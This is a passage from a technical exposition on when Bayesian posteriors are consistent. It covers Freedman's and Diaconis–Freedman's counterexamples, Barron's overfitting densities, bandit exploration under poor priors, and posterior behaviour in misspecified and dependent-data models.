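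The theorem requires the data to determine θ in the limit. Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, point out that it can fail for independent observations that come from different distributions. Suppose the ith observation is θ/i plus noise with standard deviation 1. The information about θ adds up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.64, so the infinite sequence carries less information than two observations of θ itself with the same noise. The posterior converges, but it never concentrates on a single value of θ.

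### How large the exceptional set can be

For a coin, a prior with positive density everywhere gives probability zero only to sets of length zero, so Doob's theorem guarantees consistency for every bias outside a set of length zero. Miller notes that the same argument covers any finite number of parameters, and even models where the number of parameters is unknown. However, the theorem doesn't establish consistency at any particular value, such as a bias of exactly 0.5.

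*The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* (Barron, Schervish and Wasserman, 1999) gives the extreme case of a prior that puts all its probability on one distribution. Doob's theorem applies, but the posterior is inconsistent at every other distribution. Miller replies that this misses the point, because a well-chosen prior makes the set of distributions where the posterior is inconsistent very small.

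That reply works less well in infinite dimensions, as Miller acknowledges. There is no uniform distribution over curves to serve as a neutral measure of size, and a set with probability zero under one prior may have probability one under another. Suppose one prior gives a curve independent, mean-zero normal coefficients, and a second prior doubles every coefficient. If each coefficient is divided by its standard deviation under the first prior and then squared, the long-run average of the squares is 1 for almost every curve from the first prior and 4 for almost every curve from the second. Doob's theorem for the first prior therefore guarantees nothing about the curves that the second typically produces.

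Freedman shows in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that with any finite set of possible outcomes, as with a coin, the posterior is consistent if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. A prior therefore fails only if it excludes a region around the truth. For example, if someone has a uniform prior on biases from 0 to 0.5 and the coin's true bias is 0.6, after 1,000 tosses they will typically believe that the bias is about 0.4975, give or take 0.0025. With infinitely many possible outcomes, a prior can include every neighbourhood of the truth and still fail.

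### Freedman's integers

Suppose each observation is a positive integer and the model contains every distribution on the positive integers. The true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, so the probability of 1 is 1/4 and each further integer is 3/4 as likely as the one before. Its mean is 4. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, yet with enough data leads to near certainty that the parameter is 3/4, which would make the mean 1.33. He also proved that if the true distribution gives positive probability to infinitely many integers, then for any false distribution there is a prior of this kind that leads to it.

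A simple version uses a device from Freedman's later work, which Kleijn explains. The prior puts half its probability on Q, the false geometric distribution, and spreads the other half over distributions $P_k$. Each $P_k$ is the true distribution with the probability of the integer k set to zero and the other probabilities scaled up to compensate. These distributions come arbitrarily close to the truth as k grows. The weight on $P_k$ is proportional to $e^{-3k/p_0(k)}$, where $p_0(k)$ is the true probability of k.

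Q fits the data very poorly, with a KL divergence from the truth of 2 ln 3, or about 2.2 nats per observation. Each $P_k$ fits well only until the first k appears, which rules it out permanently. The integer 20, for instance, occurs about once in 946 observations, but the prior weight on $P_{20}$ is so small that it would need about 25,800 observations without a 20 to match Q's posterior probability. For larger k, the first k takes longer to appear, but the number of observations $P_k$ needs to match Q is larger still. With probability one, the data eventually rule out every $P_k$ that might have become more probable than Q, and the posterior probability of Q tends to one.

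The KL condition fails here. Every $P_k$ excludes an outcome that the truth can produce, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite. The prior has mass near the truth in the weak sense, and even in Hellinger distance, but none within a KL divergence of 2 nats. Freedman blames a "serious prejudice about the shape of the tails". A finite sample contains information about only finitely many integers, so beliefs about the rest must come from the prior.

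A very small change to the prior can fix this. If the same prior also gave the true distribution a probability of $10^{-1000}$, the posterior would be consistent, and by the log-odds rule the true distribution would become as probable as Q after about 1,050 observations. However, nobody knows in advance which distribution to add.

Freedman's practical solution was a class of priors called tail-free. One way to build such a prior is to break a random fraction off a stick and let its length be the probability of 1, then break a random fraction off the remainder for 2, and so on. If the fractions are independent, learning the kth fraction is a separate problem, like estimating the bias of a coin from the proportion of observations equal to k among those that are at least k. Each fraction's posterior is consistent if its prior covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Diaconis and Freedman add that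 a person can specify opinions about the first N integers almost arbitrarily and use stick-breaking only for the rest. Any prior therefore has a close approximation that is consistent for every truth.

### A lump of probability in the wrong place

Many Bayesians thought Freedman's examples were contrived. Diaconis and Freedman describe the reaction as "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." They responded with examples whose priors resemble ones people use.

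*On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) shows that mixing a tail-free prior with a point mass can destroy consistency. The mixture resembles the priors Harold Jeffreys suggested for testing hypotheses, which put a lump of probability on the hypothesis under test.

This can happen when the tail-free part of the prior gives large integers extremely low probability. That part is consistent on its own, because its posterior depends only on how its members compare with one another. But its marginal likelihood drops sharply each time a new large integer appears. If the drops average more than 2.2 nats per observation, a lump of prior probability on Q will come to dominate the posterior, even though Q fits the data badly. Adding a hypothesis to a consistent prior can therefore make it inconsistent.

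### How common inconsistency is

In 1965, Freedman considered all pairs of a true distribution and a prior for observations on the integers, and proved that the consistent pairs form a meagre set, which topologists treat as negligible. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region with none of the set's points.

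In Kleijn's account of the proof, two priors count as close if they agree on enough broad features, so we can approximate any prior by one on a finite list of distributions. We can then alter each distribution so that it excludes some very large integer, and move a little probability to an arbitrary false distribution Q that excludes no integer. This hardly changes the prior. But if the true distribution can produce every integer, the data will eventually contain all the excluded ones, and the posterior will then put all its probability on Q.

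Priors very close to this one also make the posterior nearly certain of Q at some sample size, though more data may correct this later. A typical prior, in the topological sense, is close to such a prior for one false distribution after another. Its posterior never converges, and it repeatedly puts nearly all its probability near each distribution in the model, true or false.

This doesn't mean a sensible person is likely to choose an inconsistent prior, because a meagre set can have probability one. For example, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has, with probability one, equal long-run proportions of zeros and ones in its binary expansion, yet these numbers form a meagre set. The stick-breaking approximation also shows that priors consistent for every truth lie arbitrarily close to any given prior. Kleijn concludes that the frequentist needs an extra condition on the prior, which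 Doob's theorem leaves out.

### Estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution

In a 1986 paper, Diaconis and Freedman study the everyday problem of estimating an unknown number θ from observations that each equal θ plus an error. The errors have an unknown distribution that is symmetric around zero. The prior for θ is standard normal. The prior for the error distribution is a symmetrised Dirichlet, a standard prior on whole distributions. It is centred on a base distribution that the statistician chooses, in this case the Cauchy distribution. S. R. Dalal had already suggested priors of this kind for this problem.

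Distributions drawn from a Dirichlet prior put all their probability on separate points. If the real errors have a density, no two observations are equal, and for some error densities the posterior then treats them almost as if they were independent draws from the Cauchy base itself. The log-likelihood of a proposed centre t is then, on average and per observation,

$$-E\big[\ln\big(1+(X-t)^2\big)\big]$$

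apart from a constant. Suppose the true centre is 0 and nearly all the errors are close to 2 or −2, equally often. The expression is highest at t = ±√3, or about ±1.73, and the true centre falls short of that by 0.22 nats per observation. After 100 observations, 0 is typically about 22 nats behind.

Which of the two false centres the person believes in depends on chance. Each observation near 2 favours 1.73 over −1.73 by 2.6 nats, and each one near −2 favours −1.73 by the same amount. In 100 observations the two kinds typically differ in number by about 10, so the person is almost certain of one wrong answer. When the other kind becomes more numerous, they become almost certain of the other wrong answer. These reversals continue forever, while the average of the observations converges to 0.

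The density in the published example is smooth, with its highest peak at 0 and a lower peak on either side. Diaconis and Freedman argue that the failure requires a shape of this sort, since the estimate is consistent whenever the error density rises to a single peak and then falls. Replacing the Cauchy base with a normal one also helps, because the average log-likelihood then always peaks at the true centre of symmetry. Heavy tails protected the estimate from a badly centred prior in models with few parameters, but here they allow it to settle near one cluster of observations as if the other were outliers.

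Barron and colleagues trace this failure to the KL condition as well. The Dirichlet prior gives positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of the true error distribution, but none to distributions at a finite KL divergence from it. Some critics objected that the true density was never in the prior's support, because the Dirichlet prior produces only discrete distributions. Diaconis and Freedman replied that a prior of this type gives probability zero to every particular distribution, so after any failure someone could find a feature of the truth that the prior had ruled out.

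### Barron's overfitting densities

The KL condition guarantees consistency only for weak neighbourhoods. The 1999 paper details Andrew Barron's counterexample, in which the prior meets the condition but the posterior is inconsistent in Hellinger distance.

The observations are uniform between 0 and 1. Half of the prior goes to smooth densities that tilt to one side. We label each by its KL divergence t from the uniform density, where t is between 0 and 1, and give t a prior density proportional to $e^{-1/t}$, so every KL neighbourhood of the truth has positive mass. The other half goes to jagged densities like those in the earlier random-number example. For each whole number N, we divide the interval into 2N² equal cells and set the density to 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The total weight on each N is proportional to 1/N², spread evenly over all the ways of choosing the cells.

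After n observations, the log-likelihood of a smooth density with divergence t from the truth is about nt nats below that of the truth. The density's prior weight is about $e^{-1/t}$, so it contributes about $e^{-nt-1/t}$ to the marginal likelihood, relative to the likelihood of the truth. This contribution is largest at t = 1/√n, so the smooth half of the prior contributes roughly $e^{-2\sqrt n}$ in total.

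In the jagged half, if N is at least n, nearly all the observations fall in different cells. As in the random-number example, the higher likelihood of the surviving densities then offsets the loss of the others, so the group keeps almost all its original weight. The prior weight on N ≥ n is of order 1/n, so the jagged half contributes at least a multiple of 1/n, which is far more than $e^{-2\sqrt n}$. After 100 observations that favour neither direction of tilt, the odds for the jagged half are at least 7 million to 1.

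So the person becomes certain that the density jumps up at each observation and is zero on half the interval. Every jagged density is 0.77 from the true density in Hellinger distance, so more data do not reduce this error. The person's forecasts are still good, because the average over the surviving jagged densities is nearly uniform, with narrow spikes where observations have already fallen. The total excess log loss is less than 6 nats over the first 100 observations and grows only like ln n.

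This example violates the limit on the rest of the model. There are about $4^{N^2}$ jagged densities for each N, so a sieve whose entropy is a small multiple of n can include only those with N up to a multiple of √n. The prior mass outside the sieve is then of order 1/√n, but the theorem of Barron and colleagues requires it to be exponentially small in n. Weights proportional to $e^{-N^2}$ instead of 1/N² would meet this requirement.

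### Conditions that common priors meet

According to Kleijn and Zhao, Freedman's counterexamples greatly discredited Bayesian methods for infinite-dimensional models. They find this hard to justify, because Schwartz's theorem had given a sufficient condition on the prior by 1965, the year of Freedman's result on meagre sets. Ghosal and colleagues also suggest that the examples may overemphasize cases where Bayesian estimation fails.

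Choi and Ramamoorthi list three conditions, any one of which, together with the KL condition, is sufficient for consistency in Hellinger distance. One is Walker's limit on the sum of the square roots of prior masses. The other two require a sieve of limited entropy with exponentially small prior mass outside it, but use different measures of entropy.

Barron and colleagues check their own version of the conditions for several common priors. The Pólya tree prior splits an interval in half, divides the probability between the halves at random, and then repeats this within each half. If each half's share at the kth level of splitting has a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $8^k$, the prior meets the conditions for any true distribution at a finite KL divergence from the tree's central distribution. The standard deviation of the share is 0.12 at the first level but only 0.002 at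 the fifth, so the prior rarely produces the very rough densities that cause overfitting. Exponentials of random polynomial series also meet the conditions if their normal coefficients shrink fast enough.

Small changes to a prior can determine whether its estimates are consistent. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, Diaconis and Freedman (1998) consider a response that may depend on any number of yes-or-no characteristics of each subject. Their prior is a mixture over k of priors on functions of the first k characteristics. The estimates are consistent for every true function if those priors are standard normal, but usually inconsistent if they are flat. Someone who chose between the two for mathematical convenience would have no reason to expect this difference. Their 1986 paper had already advised against using priors of this kind mechanically, since in high-dimensional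 problems arbitrary details of the prior can outweigh any amount of data.

### When beliefs decide what to observe

In all these examples, the data arrive whatever the person believes. A decision-maker who chooses what to observe can get stuck on a false conclusion with a much simpler prior. Suppose a physician knows that a standard treatment helps 50 per cent of patients. A new drug actually helps 60 per cent, but she gives this a low prior probability p, and gives probability 1 − p to the drug helping only 40 per cent. She sees results only for the treatment she prescribes.

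If the doctor always prescribes the treatment that seems best for the current patient, she will never try the drug when p, her prior probability that it is better, is below one half. The standard treatment works equally well under both hypotheses, so its results leave her posterior at p forever, even though the model contains only two hypotheses and the true one has positive prior probability. Doob's argument fails at its second step, because even an infinite sequence of these results doesn't reveal how well the drug works. If the drug is better, she forgoes an average of one success in every ten patients.

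Even with a prior that favours the better treatment, she may abandon it. Suppose p is 60 per cent, so she starts with the drug. Each success multiplies the odds that the drug is better by 3/2, and each failure multiplies them by 2/3. She gives it up for good once failures outnumber successes by two. Even when the drug really is better, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)², or about 44 per cent.

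Planning ahead helps only if she expects enough patients. Suppose she will treat T patients and cares equally about all of them. If the drug is worse, trying it once loses 0.1 successes on average. If it is better, she can gain at most 0.1T. Trying it can therefore be worthwhile only if pT is greater than 1 − p, where p is her prior probability that the drug is better. If p is one in a million, the best plan for up to 999,999 patients never includes the drug.

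Thompson sampling is a popular rule that keeps some experimentation going. For each patient, the physician draws a hypothesis at random from her posterior and prescribes the treatment that would be best if that hypothesis were true. She therefore tries the drug with probability p and waits an average of 1/p patients before the first trial. The table compares this wait with the number of results she would need to reach even odds if every patient received the drug.

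| Prior probability that the drug is better | Results needed if every patient gets the drug | Average number of patients up to the first trial under Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 170 | 1 million |
| 1 in a billion | 256 | 1 billion |

The middle column follows the log-odds rule, at 0.081 nats per result. The last column grows in proportion to 1/p and counts only the wait for the first result. Che-Yu Liu and Lihong Li proved in 2016 that a poor prior has a similar effect on the regret of Thompson sampling, which is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. In a problem with two options and two hypotheses, the worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(T/p), so a prior a million times smaller can make the regret a thousand times larger.

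Even Solomonoff's universal prior can leave a decision-maker with a false belief that is never corrected. Changing the programming language that defines the prior adds at most a constant to a forecaster's total loss, but Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that it can be disastrous for a decision-maker. In some languages, a very short program encodes the hypothesis that any departure from a certain routine will end all future reward, so the hypothesis gets a large prior probability. As long as the routine yields reasonably high reward, a decision-maker with that prior never departs from it and so never finds out that the hypothesis is false.

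If the physician collects some observations regardless of her beliefs, the number of patients needed again grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against the truth. If she gives the drug to one patient in every hundred whatever she thinks of it, she will typically reach even odds after about 17,000 patients with a prior of one in a million, and after 8,500 with a prior of one in a thousand. If the drug were worse, giving it to one in every hundred of those 17,000 patients would have led to about 17 fewer successes.

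## Models that do not contain the truth

If the model doesn't contain the true distribution, the posterior can't converge to it, whatever the prior. The posterior usually concentrates instead around the distribution in the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The prior mass near that distribution then helps determine how many observations are needed, just as the prior mass near the truth does when the model contains it.

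### The closest hypothesis

Suppose buses leave exactly every 20 minutes and a passenger turns up at random times, so the waits are uniform between 0 and 20 minutes. The passenger assumes that waits follow an exponential distribution with an unknown mean μ. No exponential distribution is right, but some are worse than others. The KL divergence of the exponential with mean μ from the truth is

$$\ln\frac{\mu}{20}+\frac{10}{\mu}$$

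nats per wait. This is smallest at μ = 10, where it is 0.307. At μ = 20 it is 0.5.

Every hypothesis in the model loses likelihood to the truth, but the truth isn't competing for posterior probability. Among the hypotheses that are, the one that loses most slowly wins. Write $P^*$ for the KL-closest point. On average, each observation raises its log odds against a rival P by the difference between the two divergences, so if $P^*$ has a small prior probability w and the rival has the rest, they draw level after about

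$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/w)}{K(P_0,P)-K(P_0,P^*)}$$

observations. If the passenger is nearly sure that the mean wait is 20 minutes and gives a mean of 10 only one chance in a million, this takes 13.8/0.193, or about 72 waits. It would take just as many if the waits really were exponential with mean 10, because the exponential likelihood depends on the data only through their average.

The passenger learns the correct average wait of 10 minutes, but an exponential distribution with that mean gives a 13.5 per cent chance of waiting more than 20 minutes, which never happens. The forecasts therefore never become as accurate as those of someone who knows the timetable. When a list of hypotheses includes the truth, giving it a prior of one in a million adds at most 13.8 nats to the total log loss, whereas the passenger's wrong model adds that much every 45 waits.

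"Closest" here means closest in KL divergence, and another distance can pick a different hypothesis. Suppose the passenger also considers the hypothesis that waits are uniform between 0 and 19 minutes. Its Hellinger distance from the truth is 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the exponential with mean 10. But it makes waits above 19 minutes impossible, so its KL divergence is infinite and the first such wait will rule it out.

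Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, for independent observations, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses in the prior's support that best approximate the truth in KL divergence. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) describes the result and refers to this set as an "asymptotic carrier". Berk needed strong restrictions on the likelihood and the parameter space, and the result gave no rate.

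### Rates around the closest point

Kleijn and van der Vaart supplied rates in 2006, for infinite-dimensional models as well. The main theorem of *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* follows that of Ghosal and colleagues, with $P^*$ in place of the truth. The prior mass condition uses a neighbourhood $B^*(\varepsilon)$ defined like $B(\varepsilon)$, except that the log-likelihood ratios compare each hypothesis with $P^*$ instead of with the truth. The averages are still over data from the true distribution, so a hypothesis belongs to the neighbourhood if it does nearly as well as $P^*$ on real data, however badly both of them do. Let $\varepsilon_n\to0$ with $n\varepsilon_n^2\to\infty$, and let L be a positive constant. The conditions are

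$$\Pi(B^*(\varepsilon_n))\ge e^{-Ln\varepsilon_n^2}$$

$$\ln N_t(\varepsilon)\le n\varepsilon_n^2\quad\text{for every }\varepsilon>\varepsilon_n$$

where $N_t$ is a covering number for testing, defined below. The theorem also assumes that $K(P_0,P^*)$ is finite and that $E_0[p/p^*]$ is finite for every P in the model. Then, for a large enough constant M, the posterior probability of the distributions at distance $M\varepsilon_n$ or more from $P^*$ tends to zero.

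The working rule for prior mass therefore still applies, but the deficit is now the logarithm of one over the prior mass near $P^*$, the best hypothesis available. A prior is poor if that mass is small. Kleijn and van der Vaart know of no notion of an optimal rate for a misspecified model. They interpret the theorem to mean, roughly, that the posterior approaches $P^*$ about as fast as it would approach the truth in a correct model of the same size.

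The posterior can also concentrate faster. In one of their examples, the data come from a standard normal distribution, and the model allows only normal distributions with mean 1 or more and standard deviation 1. The KL-closest mean is 1, at the edge of the model. The excess divergence of a mean θ is ½(θ² − 1), which is roughly θ − 1 near 1. Because the excess grows in proportion to the distance from 1 instead of its square, the posterior concentrates around 1 at the rate 1/n instead of 1/√n. After 100 observations that average 0, the posterior lies about 0.01 above 1 on average. If the observations averaged 1, as expected under the model's closest distribution, it would lie about 0.08 above 1 on average.

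The effect gets stronger as the model gets worse, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that the model is right. If the true mean were −9, the typical gap after 100 observations would be about 0.001. The same thing happened with the prior that excluded biases above 0.5 when the coin's bias was 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, its posterior was about six times narrower than the posterior from a uniform prior on all biases.

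### Tests against reweighted measures

The entropy condition changes more than the prior mass condition does. When the model contains the truth, the proof bounds the numerator of Bayes' theorem using the fact that a false hypothesis's likelihood ratio against the truth averages at most 1. With $P^*$ in the denominator instead of the truth, the average can exceed 1.

If a normal model with unknown mean assumes a standard deviation of 1, but the data are actually normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the closest distribution in the model has mean 0. For one observation x, the log-likelihood ratio of mean 1 to mean 0 is x − ½, which averages −½ nat, exactly as it would if the model were correct. But the likelihood ratio itself averages $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. After ten observations, the ratio is typically around 0.007, while its average over all possible data sets is more than 3 million,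 because a few data sets with very large observations give enormous ratios.

Kleijn and van der Vaart deal with this by changing the tests to compare $P_0$ with a measure Q that has density $p_0\,p/p^*$, which is the hypothesis P reweighted at each point by the ratio $p_0/p^*$. The proof needs this test because averaging $p/p^*$ over data from $P_0$ is the same as integrating over Q. Q need not be a probability distribution. Its total mass is 4.5 in the normal example and can be infinite in general.

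Hellinger distance no longer measures how hard this test is. When the model contains the truth, the error bound comes from the average square root of the likelihood ratio, which equals 1 − ½h² and so is always below 1 for a false hypothesis. In the normal example, this average is $e^{0.25}$, or 1.28, so its nth power grows with the number of observations n and gives no useful bound on the error.

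A smaller power α works. When α is small, $1-E_0[(p/p^*)^\alpha]$ is close to α times the difference between the two KL divergences, which is positive because $P^*$ is the closest point. So some α between 0 and 1 brings the average below 1. In the normal example, the best α is 1/8, which gives an average of $e^{-1/32}$ and test errors of at most $e^{-n/32}$. If the data had the standard deviation that the model assumes, the best α would be 1/2 and the bound would be $e^{-n/8}$. Doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the number of observations needed for the same error bound, although the average evidence per observation is half a nat in both cases.

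The covering number for testing builds in this choice. $N_t(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of convex sets that cover all hypotheses at distance between ε and 2ε from $P^*$, when every member P of every set satisfies

$$\sup_{0<\alpha<1}-\ln E_0\Big[\Big(\frac{p}{p^*}\Big)^{\alpha}\Big]\ge\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}$$

Le Cam and Birgé's argument requires the sets to be convex, which makes the condition stricter than it looks, since a convex set contains mixtures that may lie outside the model. Suppose all normals have standard deviation 1, the truth is an even mixture of normals with means −2 and 2, and the model contains single normals with any mean. The closest normal in the model, $P^*$, has mean 0, and the hypotheses −2 and 2 are each 2 nats per observation worse. But their even mixture is the truth, which fits better than $P^*$, so no power α can bring the average below 1 if both hypotheses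 are in the same set, and they have to go into different sets.

A model that is itself convex avoids these complications, and the reason takes only a few lines. Mix a small amount λ of any hypothesis P into $P^*$. The mixture is still in the model, so its KL divergence from the truth can't be lower than that of $P^*$. As λ increases from 0, the divergence starts with slope $1-E_0[p/p^*]$, and this slope therefore can't be negative. It follows that the average ratio is at most 1, as in the correct case. The closest point is also unique, and a weighted form of Hellinger distance does the job:

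$$d^2(P_1,P_2)=\frac14\int\big(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2}\big)^2\,\frac{p_0}{p^*}\,dx$$

The weight makes differences count more where $P^*$ underestimates the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart apply this to mixtures of normals with standard deviation 1 and means in a fixed interval, with a Dirichlet prior on the distribution of the means. Even if the true density is not such a mixture, the posterior approaches the closest one at the rate (ln n)/√n, provided the true density is everywhere at most a constant multiple of that mixture.

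### Regression with the wrong error distribution

A misspecified model can still give correct estimates of the part of interest. In regression, each response $Y$ is $f_0(X)$ plus an error, where $f_0$ is an unknown curve. Statisticians often assume normal errors for convenience. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* shows that the posterior can still concentrate around $f_0$ when the errors are not normal.

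Under the normal model with standard deviation 1, the log-likelihood of a curve f falls with the squared residuals. If the true errors have mean μ and are independent of X, the KL divergence of f from the truth is, apart from a constant,

$$\tfrac12\,E_0\big[(f(X)-f_0(X)-\mu)^2\big]$$

This is smallest at $f=f_0+\mu$. So if the errors average zero and the model includes the true curve, the posterior concentrates on that curve, although it remains wrong about the distribution of the responses. If the model doesn't include the true curve but its set of curves is closed and convex, the posterior concentrates on the curve nearest to the true one in mean squared distance. The rate depends on the prior mass around the limiting curve and the entropy of the set of curves, as it would if the errors were normal.

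The result assumes that all the curves lie within common bounds and that the average of $e^{M|\text{error}|}$ is finite for every M. Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom violate the second assumption. A Laplace model for the errors needs no such limit on the tails, only some smoothness in the true error distribution. Because it uses absolute residuals instead of squared ones, it estimates the true curve plus the median error instead of the mean error.

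When errors are skewed, assuming normal errors leads to a different curve than assuming Laplace errors. Suppose each measurement is too high by between 0 and 3 units, with a density that falls in a straight line to zero at 3. The mean error is 1 and the median is 0.88. Suppose also that two people have the same data and the same prior on curves. With enough data, the one who assumes normal errors will become certain of a curve that is 1 unit too high, and the one who assumes Laplace errors will become certain of a curve that is 0.88 units too high. Collecting more data will not remove this 0.12 difference.

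### Two equally close hypotheses

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the average log-likelihood ratio between them is zero, and neither keeps a higher likelihood permanently. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 paper extends the main theorem to a finite set of closest points. The posterior then concentrates near the set, but the theorem doesn't determine how the posterior divides its probability among those points.

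Shalizi's *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) works out an extreme case. The data come from an even mixture of two normals with means −1 and +1, each with standard deviation 1. The model contains only the two normals, and the prior gives each of them probability ½. Averaging the two hypotheses under this prior gives the true distribution, so the first forecast is perfect.

Each observation x then adds 2x to the log odds of +1 over −1. After n observations the log odds are 2z, where z is the sum of the data. The observations average zero, so z is a random walk with no drift. Its standard deviation after n steps is √(2n), and that of the log odds is twice as large, about 28 nats after 100 observations. The posterior probability of +1 is

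$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2z}}$$

which is close to 0 or 1 unless z is within a few units of zero. After 100 observations there is about a 13 per cent chance that the posterior lies between 1 and 99 per cent. After 10,000 the chance is 1.3 per cent. The walk keeps returning to zero, so the person swings between near-certainty of +1 and near-certainty of −1 forever, with longer and longer stretches in between. Meanwhile the sample mean converges to 0.

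Learning makes this person's forecasts worse. Someone certain of either mean loses about 0.66 nats per observation compared with the true distribution, while someone who ignored the data and kept the prior would lose nothing.

An exact tie is unlikely, but a near tie behaves like one for a long time. If the mixture gives +1 a weight of 51 per cent, the log odds drift towards +1 by 0.04 nats per observation, but a single observation typically moves them up or down by about 2.8 nats. The accumulated drift reaches one standard deviation of the log odds only after about 5,000 observations, and until then the person is quite likely to be nearly certain of the worse hypothesis.

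A continuous prior does not always help. One of the exercises takes a normal prior on the mean and removes the part between −1 and +1. The posterior density then goes to zero everywhere except at those two points. With the full normal prior, the posterior stops swinging and settles on a mean of 0, but the model still fixes the variance at 1 when the data have variance 2. The person becomes certain that the data vary less than they plainly do. In an update to the post, Shalizi adds that a sensible statistician would compare the fitted model with the data and notice the mismatch, but that this check is not part of conditioning on the evidence.

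### A normal posterior with the wrong width

When a smooth model with few parameters has a single closest point inside it, the posterior becomes normal, as in the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove in their 2012 paper that

$$\sup_B\Big|\,\Pi(B\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)-N\big(\hat\theta,\tfrac1nV^{-1}\big)(B)\Big|\to0$$

in probability. Here θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate and V is the second derivative of the KL divergence at the closest parameter value θ*. The prior needs a density that is continuous and positive near θ*, and otherwise drops out of the limit.

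The centre of this normal distribution is fine, since θ̂ converges to θ*. The trouble is the width. Over repeated data sets, θ̂ varies around θ* with variance

$$\frac1n\,V^{-1}JV^{-1}$$

where J is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood for one observation. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula. In a correct model J equals V, and the expression reduces to $V^{-1}/n$, the variance of the posterior. In a wrong model the two generally differ, because V depends on how sharply the likelihood curves and J on how much the real data scatter.

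Their example is the normal model with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean, fitted to data with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. V is 1 and J is σ². A 95 per cent credible interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample mean, while the sample mean has standard deviation σ/√n. The interval therefore contains the true mean with the probability that a standard normal variable falls within 1.96/σ of zero:

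| True standard deviation σ | Coverage of the 95 per cent credible interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 16% |

The sample size doesn't appear in this calculation, so at σ = 2 an interval from a million observations misses the truth as often as one from a hundred. By contrast, the effect of a poor prior on coverage fades with more data if the model is correct. After 400 observations with σ = 2, the posterior is as narrow as 400 observations with σ = 1 would justify, but its centre is only as accurate as 100 of those would make it.

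Assuming that observations have a standard deviation of 1 when it is actually 2 also gives the prior too little weight. A normal prior with standard deviation 0.1 should count as much as 400 observations, but the model gives it the weight of only 100. The prior therefore loses its influence too soon, whether it is good or bad.

Credible intervals can also be too wide. If the passenger models uniform waits as exponential, the posterior standard deviation of the mean wait is about 10/√n minutes, but the standard deviation of the average of the actual waits is only 5.8/√n minutes. A 95 per cent credible interval therefore contains the true mean about 99.9 per cent of the time.

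An interval built from the sandwich formula has the right coverage in large samples for θ*, the best parameter value in the model. That value may not be of interest, but in both of these examples it is the true mean.

### Dependent data

All of this assumes independent observations. Shalizi set out to drop that assumption along with the assumption of a correct model. The KL divergence per observation becomes a rate, the long-run average over a growing sequence:

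$$h(\theta)=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\,E\Big[\log\frac{p(X_1,\dots,X_t)}{f_\theta(X_1,\dots,X_t)}\Big]$$

where p is the true density of the first t observations and $f_\theta$ the density under hypothesis θ. Shalizi assumes that the realised log-likelihood ratio per observation also converges to this rate. Let h(Θ) be the lowest rate that the prior supports, meaning that hypotheses with rates arbitrarily close to it have positive prior probability. No single hypothesis has to attain it.

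The main illustration is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s come in blocks of even length. A two-state machine produces it. In one state the machine either prints a 0 and stays put or prints a 1 and moves to the other state, with equal probability. In the other state it always prints a 1 and moves back. A 0 can come next only if the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, and checking this can require looking back arbitrarily far.

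The model contains only Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of previous ones. A one-step chain, which uses only the previous symbol, loses at least 0.144 nats per symbol relative to the truth, and a two-step chain loses at least 0.087. Using more previous symbols can make the loss arbitrarily small, so h(Θ) is 0, but no chain in the model has zero loss. If two-step chains have a prior probability of one in a million and one-step chains have nearly all the rest, the log-odds rule suggests that the two groups will have equal posterior probability after about 244 symbols, plus however many are needed to learn the extra transition probabilities.

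Shalizi's first theorem shows that, in the long run, the posterior density of each hypothesis shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t(h(\theta)-h(\Theta))}$, apart from factors that grow or shrink more slowly than any exponential. This bound applies to each hypothesis separately, which isn't enough to make the whole posterior concentrate, because with infinitely many hypotheses some may always fit the data unusually well. Shalizi's example is the hypothesis that the data so far will repeat forever. Every possible sequence has a hypothesis like this that fits it perfectly up to now, and nearly all of them fail soon afterwards. If the prior gives such hypotheses enough weight, new ones keep replacing those that fail.

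The remedy is again a sieve, with prior mass of at most a constant times $e^{-\beta t}$ outside it. The outside region's expected contribution to the marginal likelihood, relative to the truth, equals its prior mass. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the actual contribution exceeds $e^{-\beta t/2}$ is at most of order $e^{-\beta t/2}$, which is small enough that this happens only finitely often. The good hypotheses contribute about $e^{-t\,h(\Theta)}$, so the outside region becomes negligible if $\beta > 2h(\Theta)$. When the best hypothesis in the model is worse, $h(\Theta)$ is larger, and the prior must put less mass on hypotheses that are hard to control.

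From conditions of this kind Shalizi derived five more theorems, including concentration on the hypotheses with the lowest divergence rate and a contraction rate. Mildner found in 2026 that the proofs of all five are incorrect, while the first theorem needs only a small change. As the coin whose prior density vanishes at the truth showed, the rate theorem fails because it omits a condition on prior mass near the truth. The theorem's proof bounds the posterior probability outside a neighbourhood of size $\varepsilon_t$ by

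$$e^{t(-\varepsilon_t+\eta)}$$

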